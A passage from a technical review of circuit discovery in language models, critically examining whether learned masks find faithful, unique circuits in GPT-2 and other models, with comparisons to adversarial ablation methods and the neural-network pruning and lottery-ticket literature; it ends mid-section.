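The last two columns show why experiments that vary only the seed can mislead. With a new seed, the search tends to return to many of the same edges, and an overlap of about 20% could be mistaken for partial stability. With the penalty, the search can find accurate circuits that share far fewer edges. Seed-only runs therefore measure which circuits the search tends to find, and may miss much of what the model contains.

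"Close to chance" describes the other tasks even less well than IOI. Penalised circuits for the noun task averaged about 430 edges, and two random selections of that size would overlap by 0.7%. If the pair in the table was of typical size, its overlap was more than eight times the chance level. The second circuit is also sometimes less accurate than the first, by nearly seven points on the pronoun-number task.

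The IOI pair is also an unusually favourable case, so its 4.1% overlap shows that two circuits can differ this much but not that they usually do. In a longer series of penalised searches on IOI, the first two circuits shared 213 of their 1,654 combined edges, an overlap of 12.9%. About 27 shared edges would be expected by chance.

Chen and colleagues also found differing circuits with Edge Pruning, ACDC and EAP, so the effect is not limited to DiscoGP. It would take a separate test to show whether the circuits compute the answer in different ways.

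### Twenty circuits and their common edges

For each task, Chen and colleagues ran twenty searches with the penalty and twenty without. On IOI, the penalty cut the number of edges common to all twenty circuits from 20 to 11 and raised the total number found from 6,560 to 7,382. Accuracy fell only slightly, with the penalised IOI circuits averaging 99.6% and the worst scoring 98.8%. On the other tasks, the penalised circuits had between 9 and 37 edges in common, less than 1% of all the edges found.

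Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core, but their data suggest that IOI circuits have a small fixed part and a large variable one. The circuits had 213 edges in common after two searches, 41 after five, 25 after ten and 11 after sixteen, and the last four searches removed none. Chance would leave no common edges. A heavier penalty might have removed more of the remaining 11.

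Pythia-160M, another language model of about the same size, showed a similar pattern. On IOI, twenty circuits had 50 edges in common without the penalty and 39 with it, out of more than 11,000 in each case. But these circuits were more than twice as large as GPT-2's and chose the right name only 80% of the time. They could differ because each is a different poor approximation, so this is much weaker evidence that a model has many good circuits.

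### The three-edge circuit

Chen and colleagues tested the common edges by running them alone, with everything else set to zero. The 11 edges still chose the right name more than 90% of the time. The researchers then tried every smaller combination and found a chain of three edges that scored 86.7%:

input → first MLP block → head 10.7 → output.

Head 10.7 is head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero. The chain enters it through its value input, which determines what the head copies. Its query and key inputs, which determine where it attends, receive nothing. The words in the prompt therefore can't affect where the head attends, and its attention should spread evenly over the whole text.

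That suggests how such a small circuit could work. Wang and colleagues classed head 10.7 as a negative name mover, a head that lowers the probability of the names it attends to. If it attends equally to every word, it should suppress the repeated name about twice as much as the other name, which leaves the correct name more likely. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, the chain solves IOI by something like counting names, a much cruder method than the one Wang and colleagues traced in the full model.

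Two results on IOI suggest that the three edges are an essential core. Removing them from the circuits already found cut average accuracy to 52.3%, roughly chance. Searches that excluded them from the start never found a circuit with more than 80% accuracy.

Chen and colleagues answer that IOI combines two templates. In ABBA prompts, such as "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct name comes first. In BABA prompts, such as "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", it comes second. They searched each template separately, without the three edges, and found circuits that worked well with under 3.5% of the model's edges. In their view, the core is indispensable only if IOI is treated as a single task.

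Splitting the task makes it easier, which weakens this answer. A circuit can succeed on ABBA prompts by always outputting the first name, and on BABA prompts by always outputting the second, without detecting which name is repeated. If a single-template circuit did detect the repeated name, it should also work on the other template, which would make it a circuit for the whole task without the three edges. The searches on the mixed task failed to find such a circuit, so the single-template circuits probably rely on position. Running each on the other template would be a simple check.

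Some independent evidence supports dividing tasks up. Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which different IOI templates gave systematically different circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits from an attribution method often failed on other variants of the same task. GPT-2 could therefore handle the two templates by partly different means. If so, IOI is two behaviours, each with one or more circuits, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether one behaviour has many circuits.

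Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the full model, leaving all the others on.

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| all three | 31.2% |

The second row is evidence that no single edge is indispensable in the full model, which has other routes. They also apply this conclusion to the three-edge circuit, but cutting any edge of that circuit leaves no path from input to output.

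The third row is hard to explain. The first cut barely lowers accuracy, but the second lowers it by nearly 70 points. Cutting one link already breaks a chain, so the second cut should do no further damage. The edges are not parallel routes; if they were, and any two were enough, this pattern would make sense. Longer routes might account for it, because head 10.7 also feeds later components and the first MLP block feeds nearly everything. But it would then be quite a coincidence that cutting any of the three pairs gives the same accuracy to within 0.3 points.

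The 31% score is strange because guessing would score 50%. The damaged model favours the repeated name on more than two thirds of prompts, so something in the rest of the network must be pushing towards the wrong answer. Yet Chen and colleagues describe an almost identical score, 31.3% for everything outside the three-edge circuit, as close to chance. Without an explanation of these numbers, the table is poor evidence for or against a core.

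### A proof by counting

Chen and colleagues also argue from theory that a model should contain several accurate circuits with little overlap. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the score of each possible answer, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of what its edges add. On one prompt, four edges might add 2.0, 1.1, 1.6 and 1.4 to the right name's lead over the wrong one. The first two add 3.1 in total and the last two add 3.0. The pairs share no edges but have nearly the same effect, and the small difference does not matter if the right name is well ahead. It is harder to find sets of edges whose sums agree on every prompt.

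The proof deals with this by counting:

1. Write down a circuit's effect on every answer score for every test prompt. This gives a list of D numbers. Round each to the nearest multiple of a small amount δ.
2. If each edge adds at most B to any score, a circuit with s edges adds at most sB. The number of possible rounded lists is then at most (2sB/δ + 1) to the power D, give or take some rounding.
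3. If there are more circuits with s edges than possible lists, at least two circuits must have the same list. Their effects then differ by at most δ on every score.
4. Only a limited number of circuits can overlap heavily with any given one. If enough circuits have the same list, some pair of them must have a low overlap.
5. Suppose the model's preferred answer always leads by at least γ. A circuit whose scores all stay within γ/2 of the model's will then give the same answers.

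The argument's steps are sound, but they rest on strong assumptions. The first is that each edge has a fixed effect and that these effects add up. This is reasonable for small changes to a network, but these circuits leave out about 97% of the edges, and attention heads and MLP blocks are far from linear over changes that large.

The second problem is more basic. Step 3 shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and they could both be wrong about the model in the same way. To reach step 5, the proof assumes that the circuits' scores stay close to the model's, which is much of what it needs to prove.

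The counting in step 3 also fails for realistic numbers of prompts. The formal proof uses one switch for each head and MLP block, which gives GPT-2 small 156 switches and at most 2^156 circuits. Each number on a list can take at least two values, so even with one score per prompt, the bound on the number of lists for D prompts is at least 2^D. Once D reaches 156, the argument no longer guarantees that two circuits match.

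Switching to the model's 32,491 edges extends the guarantee, but not far enough. There are roughly 2^6,400 circuits with 1,000 edges. If δ is as large as the biggest effect of any single edge, each number can take about 2,000 values, and the guarantee holds only up to just below 600 numbers. Even one prompt produces more than that if the list includes a score for each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens.

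None of this implies that low-overlap circuits are rare. Edges probably have similar effects on similar prompts, so the number of distinct lists could be far smaller than the bound. The theorem does not establish that GPT-2 has low-overlap circuits, and the evidence for them comes from the experiments.

### Parallel circuits or backups

Researchers already knew that GPT-2 has some redundancy. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name mover heads, backup heads took over, and later work found similar self-repair elsewhere, called the hydra effect. These backups are mostly idle until an ablation removes the main mechanism. Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits differ because all of them are active whenever the model runs normally.

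The difference matters because an idle backup does not explain the model's ordinary behaviour. Suppose B in the A-or-B model copies X only when A is 0. In a normal run, A copies X and B is always 0. If a researcher ablates A, B starts copying X and the output stays correct. Circuits A and B therefore each match the model perfectly when run alone, as they did in the original version. Tests of sufficiency cannot distinguish the two versions, but recording B during a normal run would.

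Chen and colleagues mainly test a circuit by running it with everything else set to zero, which changes the input to nearly every component and could itself trigger a backup. A score of 100% under those conditions doesn't show that the circuit was active in the intact model.

One of their own measurements also counts against parallel circuits. Removing the first of the two IOI circuits from GPT-2 leaves 31,333 edges, including 1,193 of the 1,289 in the second circuit. If each circuit could produce the answer independently, the second should still do so. Instead, accuracy falls to 46%, slightly below guessing.

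This could happen in two obvious ways. Both circuits may depend on the 96 edges they share, in which case those edges contain a core. Or the second circuit may work only when the rest of the model is switched off, in which case it is not an independent route in the intact model. The completeness term in the loss makes the second explanation more likely, because it rewards a search for including edges whose removal disrupts the rest of the model. Restoring the 96 shared edges and measuring accuracy again would help distinguish the two.

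## The case that a mask can build a circuit the model does not use

If the second IOI circuit works only while the rest of GPT-2 is switched off, the search may have built it. A mask can't change any weights, but each choice of which parts to switch off gives a different network, and the search keeps whichever one scores best. Some of those networks could compute the right answer in a way that the intact model never does.

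### How errors cancel

Suppose that three components affect a model's preference for "her" over "his" after "The princess lost". A adds 4, B subtracts 4 and C adds 1, so the model prefers "her" by 1. If a researcher sets both A and B to zero, the preference is still 1. The circuit containing only C therefore matches the model's preference exactly, but only because the errors from removing A and B cancel. Both components matter in the full model, since removing only A changes the preference to −3 and removing only B changes it to 5.

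*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out that ablating everything outside a circuit at once tests only one of a vast number of possible ablations, and that a mask search can select which one is tested.

Dropping components can also give a network an ability that the full model lacks. In this example, the numbers are each component's contribution to the preference for "is" over "when" as the next word:

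| Components on | After a male name | After a female name |
|---|---|---|
| P | +2 | +1 |
| Q | −1 | −2 |
| R | −1 | +1 |
| P, Q and R | 0 | 0 |
| P and Q | +1 | −1 |

The full model does not favor "is" or "when" after either kind of name. Without R, it outputs "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. With only three components, the numbers must be chosen carefully to produce this effect. But a model with 1,000 nodes contains about 10⁵⁷ circuits of 30 nodes, and gradient descent is good at finding the ones that perform the task.

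### A nonsense task

In February 2026 Jacob Drori, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, repeated the weight-sparse transformer experiments of Gao and colleagues with models trained on simple stories. He mostly reproduced the main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. This held for choosing "he" or "she" after a name and for a simplified version of IOI. On a third task, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits. The circuits also looked interpretable.

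Drori then tested whether the circuits reflected what the models do. One reason for doubt was that masks had made even untrained networks perform well in earlier work. Drori changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The mask reached more than 95% accuracy on this nonsense task with about 30 nodes, while the real task needed about 10 for a similar loss. Drori found the larger circuit somewhat reassuring, but worried that so few nodes were enough.

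The nonsense circuit probably uses some information the model really has. A model that chooses between "he" and "she" must represent the gender of a name, and the mask may have connected this information to two arbitrary words. But the result shows that a small, accurate circuit is not enough evidence that the model performs the task.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, ran a similar control on a vision transformer that classifies images. Each mask had to give images of one class a high score for an unrelated class, such as alligators. The circuits did this with 92.9% accuracy on new images, using 19% of the model's nodes. With random labels, accuracy was 52.5%, close to chance. The random-label result is a check on the test, but it doesn't show that masks can't memorise, because random labels contain no rule that could carry over to new images.

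Zhang's solution is to train each mask to reproduce the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels. Training then does not reward a circuit for performing a task that the model cannot do, or for correcting the model's mistakes. In one heavily pruned model, circuits trained on labels recognised their class with 90.4% accuracy, against 82.6% for the model. However, errors can still cancel under the new target, as in the princess example, where C alone matches the model's output exactly.

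### Nodes that change their role

Drori also compared what the same nodes do in the circuit and in the full model. One pronoun circuit used a single attention head, which in the full model attends strongly from the last word to the name. The circuit had dropped every node that directs the head's attention, so the head attended equally to all the words. The circuit still worked because the nodes that supply the information the head copies were active on names and almost inactive elsewhere.

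Drori concludes that the circuit misses a crucial part of the model's computation. The three-edge IOI circuit from GPT-2 has the same gap.

Some nodes also changed meaning between the full model and the circuit. One had negative activations on female names in the circuit but positive activations on male names in the full model. This change is fairly mild, because the node distinguishes the genders in both cases. Two other changes are more serious. In a circuit for the simplified IOI task, one node tracked the gender of the first name and suppressed "him" accordingly. In the full model, its activation at that point in the sentence did not depend on the first name. Another node separated questions from statements only in the circuit.

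These comparisons test the second part of faithfulness, whether the circuit computes its answer the same way the model does. The last two nodes cannot do the same job in the full model, because they don't carry the necessary information there. Drori chose these examples by hand, so they do not show how common the problem is.

### Two rules that fit the same prompts

Drori's simplified IOI prompts have the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the correct next word is "him", which matches the first name. The training prompts always paired a male name with a female one. A circuit could therefore succeed by matching the gender of the first name, or by choosing the opposite of the second:

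| First name, second name | Correct word | Match the first | Opposite of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo, Mia | him | him | him |
| Mia, Leo | her | her | her |
| Leo, Peter | him | him | her |
| Mia, Rita | her | her | him |

Training used only prompts like those in the top two rows. Both rules give the correct answer on all of them, so the task loss cannot favour either one. The sparsity penalty and the random parts of the search determine which rule the circuit follows.

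The model that Drori tested gives the right word a mean probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender prompts, counting only "him" and "her". Drori ran 100 searches with different starting values and data orders, and 77 met the cut-off for task loss. Many of those 77 circuits gave the right word a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, as a circuit would if it used only the second name, while others handled these prompts well. Changing the seed could therefore reverse a circuit's behaviour on new prompts, even among circuits that met the cut-off.

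Drori infers that the model must match the first name. It can't rely only on the second name, or it would fail on same-gender prompts too. But it could use both rules, with more weight on the first name, which might also explain why it does slightly worse when the genders match. In that case, the failed circuits would isolate a minor rule that the model really uses, but they would still make badly wrong predictions about the model.

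Adding same-gender prompts to the training data would separate these two rules, but not other pairs that nobody has thought to test.

### The normalisation shortcut

Before a transformer reads out an answer, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size. Drori noticed that this step, called layer normalisation, can make a small circuit look much stronger than it is.

Suppose 40 nodes each add 0.5 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 20, and the full stream has a size of 10. After normalisation, the signal is 20/10 = 2. A circuit with only four of these nodes has a total of 2. If removing everything else shrinks the stream to a size of 1, the signal after normalisation is 2/1 = 2, so the four nodes appear as effective as all 40.

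Drori confirmed that the stream is smaller in pruned models, then froze the scales, so that for each batch of prompts the circuit had to use the divisors the full model computed. In the example, this would reduce the circuit's signal from 2 to 0.2. As expected, the searches needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss.

Freezing the scales had a mixed effect on generalisation. The resulting circuits handled same-gender prompts better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, which surprised Drori. The settings may partly explain this, because Drori tuned them once for each model and task and then used them for all 100 seeds, so an unlucky choice would have affected every run. Drori still thinks freezing the scales is the right procedure, but it does not solve the whole problem.

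Zhang found the same shortcut in the vision transformer. Freezing the scales cost circuits trained on labels 22.6 percentage points of accuracy. Freezing them during training was unstable, because replacing nodes with their averages can make some values far larger than usual, and dividing by the original scale then causes an overflow. Nine circuits collapsed to zero nodes. Zhang's alternative is to divide by whichever is larger, the full model's scale or the circuit's own:

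divisor = max(full model's scale, circuit's scale).

This rule prevents amplification without causing an overflow. It also changed a conclusion about which models are simpler. A model that had lost 70% of its weights had slightly larger circuits than the original when the rule was applied, but there was no clear difference without it.

### How far the replication reaches

Drori used zero ablation instead of the mean ablation used by Gao and colleagues, because zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits. Drori later suggested that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. The failures are therefore not direct evidence against the circuits that Gao and colleagues published. One of those circuits, for closing brackets, correctly predicted new mistakes in the unpruned model.

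Drori also tried to measure faithfulness directly, by ranking nodes by how much their removal harmed the full model and counting how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But Drori was not convinced by this measure, because the missing nodes might matter only because they keep activations in their normal range. Drori's overall conclusion covers only the pruning algorithm and leaves open whether training models with sparse weights is a good idea.

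Gao and colleagues presented their work at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. The conference abstract still describes the circuits as validated "with considerable rigor", and neither it nor the lay summary responds to Drori.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint that average ablation can push a model into unfamiliar states, but argue that this should harm performance much more often than it helps, so it is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are. This is plausible for an ablation chosen at random, but a mask search selects for the rare ablations that help.

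Their second defence is that removing the circuit from the full model severely damages performance. This shows that the model depends on those nodes, but not that they do the same thing in the model as in the circuit. They also say that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test. Part of this test replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with their values on other, randomly chosen text, and in early experiments even this part was much harder to pass than average ablation.

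### What a faithfulness score measures

The choice of ablation matters even for circuits found without a search. In 2024, Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used exactly the same ablation procedure. The studies differed in what they ablated, what they replaced it with, and whether they ablated every token or only some.

The hand-traced IOI circuit scored lower when the ablation used activations from another prompt instead of averages, and when it covered every token position. The score rose as the average included more prompts, and was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence.

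The score even depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and by 0.1 on another, while the circuit does so by 3 and by 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%. Dividing on each prompt and then averaging gives 538%, because the second prompt alone scores 1,000%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation. Miller and colleagues found substantially higher scores with the second, and a few individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

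A score therefore means little without an exact description of how it was measured. A learned mask adds another problem because the search fits the circuit to one ablation.

Later work has not agreed on a better replacement value. Haider and colleagues prefer swapped inputs because the circuit then has to overcome active evidence for a wrong answer. Gao and colleagues found in early experiments that swapped inputs made good scores much easier to get but gave unsatisfying circuits. In one of their tasks, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the swap leaves that name in place, and a circuit could pass without the part of the model that copies the name.

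### Random and adversarial ablation

Another approach is to stop relying on a single ablation. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (2025)* treats a part as unimportant only if a researcher can remove any amount of it, alone or together with other unimportant parts, without changing the output. Bushnaq and colleagues set the strength of each part to

g + (1 − g) × r,

where g is the part's importance and r is a number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always stays fully on. A part with g = 0 can take any strength, depending on r. The search has to find a small set of important parts that works both when r is random and when an adversary chooses r to do as much damage as possible.

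In the princess example, suppose the circuit keeps only C. If A and B have strengths a and b, the preference for "her" is 1 + 4a − 4b. With random strengths, the circuit gives the wrong answer 28% of the time. An adversary switches A off and B fully on, which lowers the preference to −3. To match the model under every such ablation, the circuit has to include A and B as well.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a 67-million-parameter language model. They split its weight matrices into about 10,000 active pieces that together approximate the original weights. These pieces are simpler than attention heads and can span several of them. They then searched for the pieces that predict "her" after "The princess lost", once with an ordinary mask and once with random and adversarial ablation. The intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.586.

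| Search | Pieces kept | Everything else off | Everything else random | Everything else adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Random ablation alone was not enough. A search that used it without an adversary kept 14 pieces, but the probability still fell below 0.0005 under adversarial ablation.

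The difference in size is partly due to the settings, because the ordinary search used a sparsity penalty about 11 times as heavy. In a second example, closing an angle bracket, the penalty was only twice as heavy, and the ordinary search still kept 14 pieces against 158. That example also shows that an ordinary test can be very misleading. Removing the output of one attention layer from the intact model cut the probability of the right bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing the same kind of pieces from the 158-piece circuit, with everything else off, left the probability at almost exactly 1.

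Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that the small circuits must be unfaithful because they often outperform the model. This argument is too broad, because it would also count the 150-piece circuit as unfaithful. That circuit outperforms the model by even more when everything else is turned off.

The six-piece circuit corresponds almost exactly to the two strongest routes in the 150-piece circuit. One route carries the information that a princess is female, and the other responds to the verb "lost". The smaller circuit lacks the means to suppress routes that lead to other words. An ordinary mask can therefore find a real part of the mechanism and still give a false impression of how much else is involved.

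### How strong should the adversary be?

An adversary can also make a good circuit fail. Suppose 1,000 idle parts each add or subtract 0.01 at random. Their total effect is usually around 0.3, which is too small to matter. But an adversary can remove the parts that subtract and keep the roughly 500 that add, for a total of about 5. The circuit then fails even though the model was not meaningfully using any of these parts.

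To limit this, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same ablation for a whole batch of text when they split up the weights, so that it can't exploit the noise in one sentence. This doesn't help when the search covers only a single prompt, as in the princess example. They argue that all 150 pieces probably play some role, because the search would otherwise have dropped them, but for some pieces that role may only be to stop an adversary from exploiting them.

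Their own decomposition withstands only a weak adversary. The KL divergence from the model was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 25 after 160 steps, and 40 after 320. They have no firm rule for how much robustness to require, but suggest considering which ablations a researcher might realistically perform.

They also doubt that circuits from earlier mask-learning methods are faithful, because those methods did not train against such ablations. The suspicion is reasonable but needs testing for each circuit. Edge Pruning, for example, passed a different check on GPT-2, in which every edge that mattered in the full model also mattered in the circuit.

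Even a perfect adversary would not make a circuit unique. In the A-or-B model, circuit A would pass however much of B the adversary removed, and vice versa. Adversarial ablation can expose a circuit that depends on cancelled errors, but it cannot single out one of two routes that both work.

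## What pruning research found about masks

Engineers used masks to shrink neural networks long before anyone used them to explain behaviour. They trained a network, set most of its weights to zero, and then usually trained the remaining weights a little more to recover lost accuracy. This practice, called pruning, can remove more than 90% of a network's weights without harming its accuracy, as Frankle and Carbin (2018) note in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*.

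A pruning mask only has to leave a network that works, so its faithfulness to the original network hardly matters. But pruning researchers have studied whether a network has one good mask or many, and whether it matters which weights a mask keeps. Most of their results date from 2018 to 2020 and concern image classifiers.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Pruned networks had a puzzling weakness. If researchers kept the mask but started again from new random weights, the small network usually learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin found a way around this:

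1. Give a network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the weights that ended up closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved values and train them again.

Repeating the cycle and removing a fraction of the remaining weights each time gives smaller networks. Frankle and Carbin pruned a small handwritten-digit classifier to 21% of its weights. The pruned network reached its lowest loss on held-out data 2.5 times as fast as the same pruned network with new random weights, and was half a percentage point more accurate.

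Frankle and Carbin hypothesize that a large network with random weights contains at least one subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained for no longer than the full network. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket because its initial weights happened to be lucky. The hypothesis doesn't imply that there is only one winning ticket, and Frankle and Carbin suggest that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidates.

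A ticket differs from a circuit because researchers retrain its surviving weights after choosing the mask. Retraining can change what those weights do, so a mask can succeed even if the parts it keeps did nothing useful in the original network.

### Different masks, similar accuracy

In *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks*, Paganini and Forde (2020) asked whether different pruning methods find the same ticket. They pruned a small digit-recognition network in rounds, each time removing 20% of what remained in each layer. Some methods removed individual weights, and others removed whole channels, which are groups of weights that take the same input.

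The pruning studies compared different methods from the same initial weights, not one method across different initial weights. Masks from different initial weights are hard to compare because swapping two hidden neurons, along with all their connections, changes the mask but not what the network computes. Two networks with different initial weights could therefore have the same mechanism and almost no overlap between their masks. Repeated circuit searches avoid this problem because they all use the same trained model.

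Paganini and Forde found that the methods that removed channels produced masks with similar accuracy but "little to no overlap". After five rounds, three ways of ranking the channels gave accuracies of 94.1% to 95.1%. But removing channels at random gave 94.0%, so the masks may differ because the choice of channels hardly mattered. The choice of individual weights mattered far more. After ten rounds, removing the smallest weights left an accuracy of 96.5%, while removing weights at random left 11.3%, about the level of guessing.

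Paganini and Forde also found that overlap fell as pruning continued, but this is partly because the masks got smaller. The overlap expected by chance is 33% when each mask keeps half the weights and under 6% after ten rounds of pruning.

Pruned networks with similar accuracy also made mistakes on different images. After 18 rounds, the best of eight networks scored 87.4%, but averaging the predictions of all eight gave 91.0%, even though two of them did no better than chance.

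### When training settles on a solution

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, studied a different kind of stability. They trained a network for a while, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the data in a different random order. If the copies ended with weights W₁ and W₂, they then measured the error of every network on the straight line between them:

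(1 − α)W₁ + αW₂, for α from 0 to 1.

They called training stable if the error along this line never rose more than two percentage points above the average error at its two ends. When they made the copies before any training, only the smallest network was stable. For the others, error along the line rose to the level of random guessing. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, became stable after 3% of training, and the larger ResNet-50 after 20%.

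This helped explain why the lottery ticket procedure had failed on larger networks. At extreme levels of pruning, tickets matched the full network's accuracy only if their training was stable. Resetting the surviving weights to their values from early in training, instead of their initial values, often solved the problem. Two copies of a pruned ResNet-20 disagreed on about 1,100 of 10,000 test images when training was unstable, and on about 350 when it was stable.

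These experiments compare trained weights under a single mask, so they give no estimate of how much masks vary. They do give a reason for caution about measures such as overlap, because two solutions can differ greatly weight by weight and still belong to one connected region of good solutions. Even after training became stable, the distance between the two full-size ResNet-20 copies was more than half the distance a network travels over all of training.

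### Shuffling a mask

In 2020 two teams independently tested whether it matters which weights a mask keeps, or only how many it keeps in each layer. They shuffled the masks within each layer, so if a mask kept 100 of a layer's 1,000 weights, the shuffled version kept 100 chosen at random. They then trained a network with each version and compared the accuracy.

*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) applied this test to four methods that prune a network before training. Shuffling never reduced performance and sometimes improved it. One method, GraSP, performed just as well when it kept the weights with the lowest usefulness scores. GraSP's masks outperformed fully random pruning in most settings, but evidently not because its scores identified important weights.

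In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) gave the pruning methods images with scrambled pixels and random labels. The resulting masks worked just as well once the networks had trained on real data. The researchers then replaced the methods with a simple formula that set the share of weights to keep in each layer, with more in the early layers, and chose those weights at random. The table shows their results for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The full network scores 94.6%.

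| How the mask chose weights | Weights before retraining | 90% removed | 95% removed | 98% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery ticket procedure | initial values | 92.6% | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| At random, with a set share per layer | initial values | 93.0% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| Largest trained weights | trained values | 94.1% | 93.0% | 90.8% |
| Largest trained weights | trained values, shuffled within each layer | 92.4% | 91.3% | 88.5% |

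The top two rows show that a random mask can match a lottery ticket if each layer keeps a suitable share of its weights. The bottom two rows show that the exact arrangement matters for trained weights. Shuffling the trained values within each layer, without changing the mask, lowered accuracy by about two points. Frankle and colleagues likewise found that shuffling the mask lowered accuracy when they pruned after training.

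Circuit masks apply to trained weights, so the result in the top rows does not transfer to them. The bottom rows are closer to the circuit setting, but retraining probably repairs most of the damage there. A network with shuffled weights and no further training would presumably score far below 92%.

Later work also suggests that learned masks can be more specific than those produced by the methods of 2020, even early in training. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) learns a probability of keeping each weight. Its masks consistently outperformed shuffled versions of themselves on ResNet-20, especially when few weights remained. In another network, its masks kept about the same share of each layer as other methods' masks, which suggests that its advantage comes from choosing better individual weights.

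### Masks that make untrained networks work

The pruning result closest to circuit search comes from *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019), which trained only a mask over frozen random weights. As in several circuit methods, each switch in the mask was on with probability σ(θ), but there was no sparsity penalty.

Without a mask, or with a random one, these networks are right about 10% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A learned mask reached 95.3% on handwritten digits and 65.3% on CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues then scaled up the surviving weights in each layer to compensate for the missing ones, which raised the scores to 97.8% and 76.3%. Networks with trained weights scored 97.7% and 78.3%. The normalisation shortcut in transformers is similar, because removing parts of the network also changes the scale of what remains.

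*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) scaled this up to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its method gives every weight a trainable score and keeps the highest-scoring weights in each layer. From a network with 69 million random weights, it selected 20.6 million that classified 73.3% of images correctly, the same accuracy as a ResNet-34 with 21.8 million trained weights.

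Choosing which weights to keep is therefore a form of training. If a mask enables a random network to recognise dogs, the mask has created the mechanism rather than found one that was already there. The nonsense-task result suggests that masks can do the same in trained networks.

Ramanujan and colleagues explain the result by counting. Suppose each possible subnetwork has a tiny probability q of performing well. If there were S independent subnetworks, the probability that none of them did would be

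(1 − q)^S,

which approaches zero as S grows. Real subnetworks share weights and are not independent, but some of the evidence fits this explanation. Masks that kept 30% to 70% of the weights did best on CIFAR-10, and the number of possible masks is largest at 50%. Wider networks also did better when the number of surviving weights stayed the same.

The same argument suggests that small circuits are less vulnerable. There are roughly 2^61,000,000 ways to keep 20.6 million weights out of 69 million, but only about 2^6,400 circuits with 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small. A search over edges therefore has far less freedom to build something new than a search over individual weights. But it may also need less, because choosing between two names is much easier than classifying photographs, and a trained language model already contains useful parts. The results on untrained networks show that a mask search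 can build a mechanism, but not how often this happens with small circuits in trained models.

### BERT subnetworks and fine-tuning seeds

The pruning study most similar in subject to circuit research is *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky, 2020). Prasanna and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model with 144 attention heads, on nine language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. For each task they used five seeds to set the initial weights of a small output layer. They then removed the heads and MLP blocks with the lowest importance scores for as long as the model kept at least 90% of its performance.

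The surviving heads varied a lot between seeds. Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but covers more than two runs, was between 0.15 and 0.32. If half the heads survive each run, that corresponds to an average overlap of about 40% to 49% between two runs, compared with 33% by chance. Prasanna and colleagues attribute the variation to most heads having similarly low importance scores at any given step, so that pruning any one of several would work about equally well.

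Some heads and MLP blocks still survived under all five seeds. For most tasks, they held 10% to 26% of the model's weights but scored only about 10 points below the full model on average.

The masks came from an attribution method, not from learned switches, and each seed produced a different fine-tuned model that may have relied on different heads. The kappa values therefore don't measure the instability of a circuit search. Scoring one fine-tuned model several times, with different samples of data, would separate variation in the scoring from variation between models.

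Retraining makes BERT's masks even less informative about where a function is. Prasanna and colleagues reset the parts kept in each subnetwork to their pre-trained weights and fine-tuned them again. Randomly chosen heads and MLP blocks then mostly performed as well as the selected ones. Even subnetworks built mainly from the rejected parts averaged 0.67 across the tasks, compared with 0.42 for always guessing the most common answer.

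*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020) found that masks can also transfer between tasks. The researchers pruned BERT using its original training task, predicting hidden words. They then fine-tuned the pruned model on ten other tasks, each at the highest level of pruning where a mask made for that task still matched the full model. On five of the ten, the mask from word prediction matched the full model too. Because the same mask works for several tasks after retraining, we cannot use it to identify which parts of the model perform any one of them.

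### Masks on fixed, trained weights

Two studies from outside circuit research trained masks on networks that had already learned their tasks and kept the weights fixed, which makes their methods much closer to circuit search.

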